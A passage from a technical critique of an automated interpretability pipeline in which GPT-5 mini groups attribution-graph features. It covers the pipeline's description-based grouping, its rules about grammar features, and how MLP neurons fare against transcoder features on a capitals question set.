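Grouping by description can put units together because they share a topic, even if they do different things. Two features that fire on mentions of Texas could both get the description "Texas" even if they have opposing effects on the answer, a combination that Arora and colleagues often saw. Grouping by description can also separate units that have the same effect. A feature for Texan cities and one for cowboys might both promote "Austin" but end up in different groups.

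Patel and colleagues reduce the first problem by including promoted and suppressed tokens in the evidence for each description. However, a feature can also affect the output through later layers, and a general list of promoted tokens doesn't show what the feature does on a particular prompt. The pipeline also ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its connections to other features. It could therefore group a feature that recognises Texas early in the network with one that represents Texas much later, which would hide a step in the computation.

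The instructions also require separate groups for some functions. A feature that represents Texas must not share a group with one that promotes the word "Texas", and features that suppress a concept get a group of their own. These distinctions are useful, but they determine in advance what kinds of groups the pipeline can find.

The rules on grammar have an even larger effect. In the first phase, GPT-5 mini must not create groups for grammatical or structural patterns "under any circumstances", but the shared instructions make an exception for prompts about grammar. This conflict matters because several of the reference graphs are about grammar. In one, the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", and features that track the plural subject could end up ungrouped.

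GPT-5 mini would probably also leave out the six neurons that help Llama 3.1 8B choose the word after "an". How it grouped the feature that seems to detect "is" but promotes "capital" would depend on the feature's description. If the five texts and the promoted tokens didn't reveal the connection with capitals, GPT-5 mini would probably treat it as a grammar feature.

Other instructions make the result look more orderly by calling for a cohesive graph that brings out the prompt's main meaning, in which each group should seem connected to at least one other. A clear graph is therefore weak evidence that the model's computation was equally clear. It is also much harder to find out how GPT-5 mini weighed several pages of instructions than to check Birardi and Paulo's thresholds.

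*Circuit-Diff* (2026) makes a factual edit and selects the features whose role in the attribution graph changes, which avoids relying on a language model to decide which features are relevant. It then groups the selected features by role, following the procedure of Birardi and Paulo.

### Raw neurons and transcoder features

Patel and colleagues repeated the capitals test with Gemma's MLP neurons to see whether the pipeline works on other units. They collected activating texts for the neurons from the same corpus they had used for the transcoder features. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the neuron may respond to different things in each case, so they wrote a separate description for each sign and used the one that matched the sign of the neuron's activation in the graph.

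| Units | Average number per graph | Grouped | Ungrouped | Share grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 148.1 | 32.1 | 116.0 | 21.6% |
| Transcoder features | 44.6 | 26.8 | 17.8 | 60.2% |

The researchers kept up to 150 neurons per graph so that the number of grouped units would be similar. This choice lowers the share of neurons that get grouped, because it adds less influential neurons, which are less likely to fit a group. The 15 reference graphs give a rough estimate of this effect, since the pipeline grouped 54% of their top 50 transcoder features and 45% of their top 150. That nine-point drop is much smaller than the 39-point gap between neurons and transcoder features, so the number of units probably explains only a small part of the gap.

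Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't represent a single concept. This fits what researchers know about polysemantic neurons, but the descriptions may also be inadequate. According to *NeuronScope*, methods that describe a neuron in a single pass work poorly when the neuron responds to several concepts. If a neuron responds to Texas and to several unrelated things, five examples may not include Texas, and GPT-5 mini would then leave the neuron ungrouped even if it responded to Texas on this prompt. Splitting each neuron's activating texts into clusters before describing them would help tell the two explanations apart.

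Some missing groups matter for understanding the answer. On the question about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the transcoder features formed a group for Vermont but the neurons did not. For Wilmington, in Delaware, the neurons formed no groups for nearby Philadelphia or New Jersey. The paper does not report how often the neurons formed a group for the right state or country across all 100 questions, or how well their groups scored on the detection tests. The companion paper to ADAG found that small circuits of neurons can account for a model's behaviour, so a neuron the pipeline leaves ungrouped may still be important for the answer.
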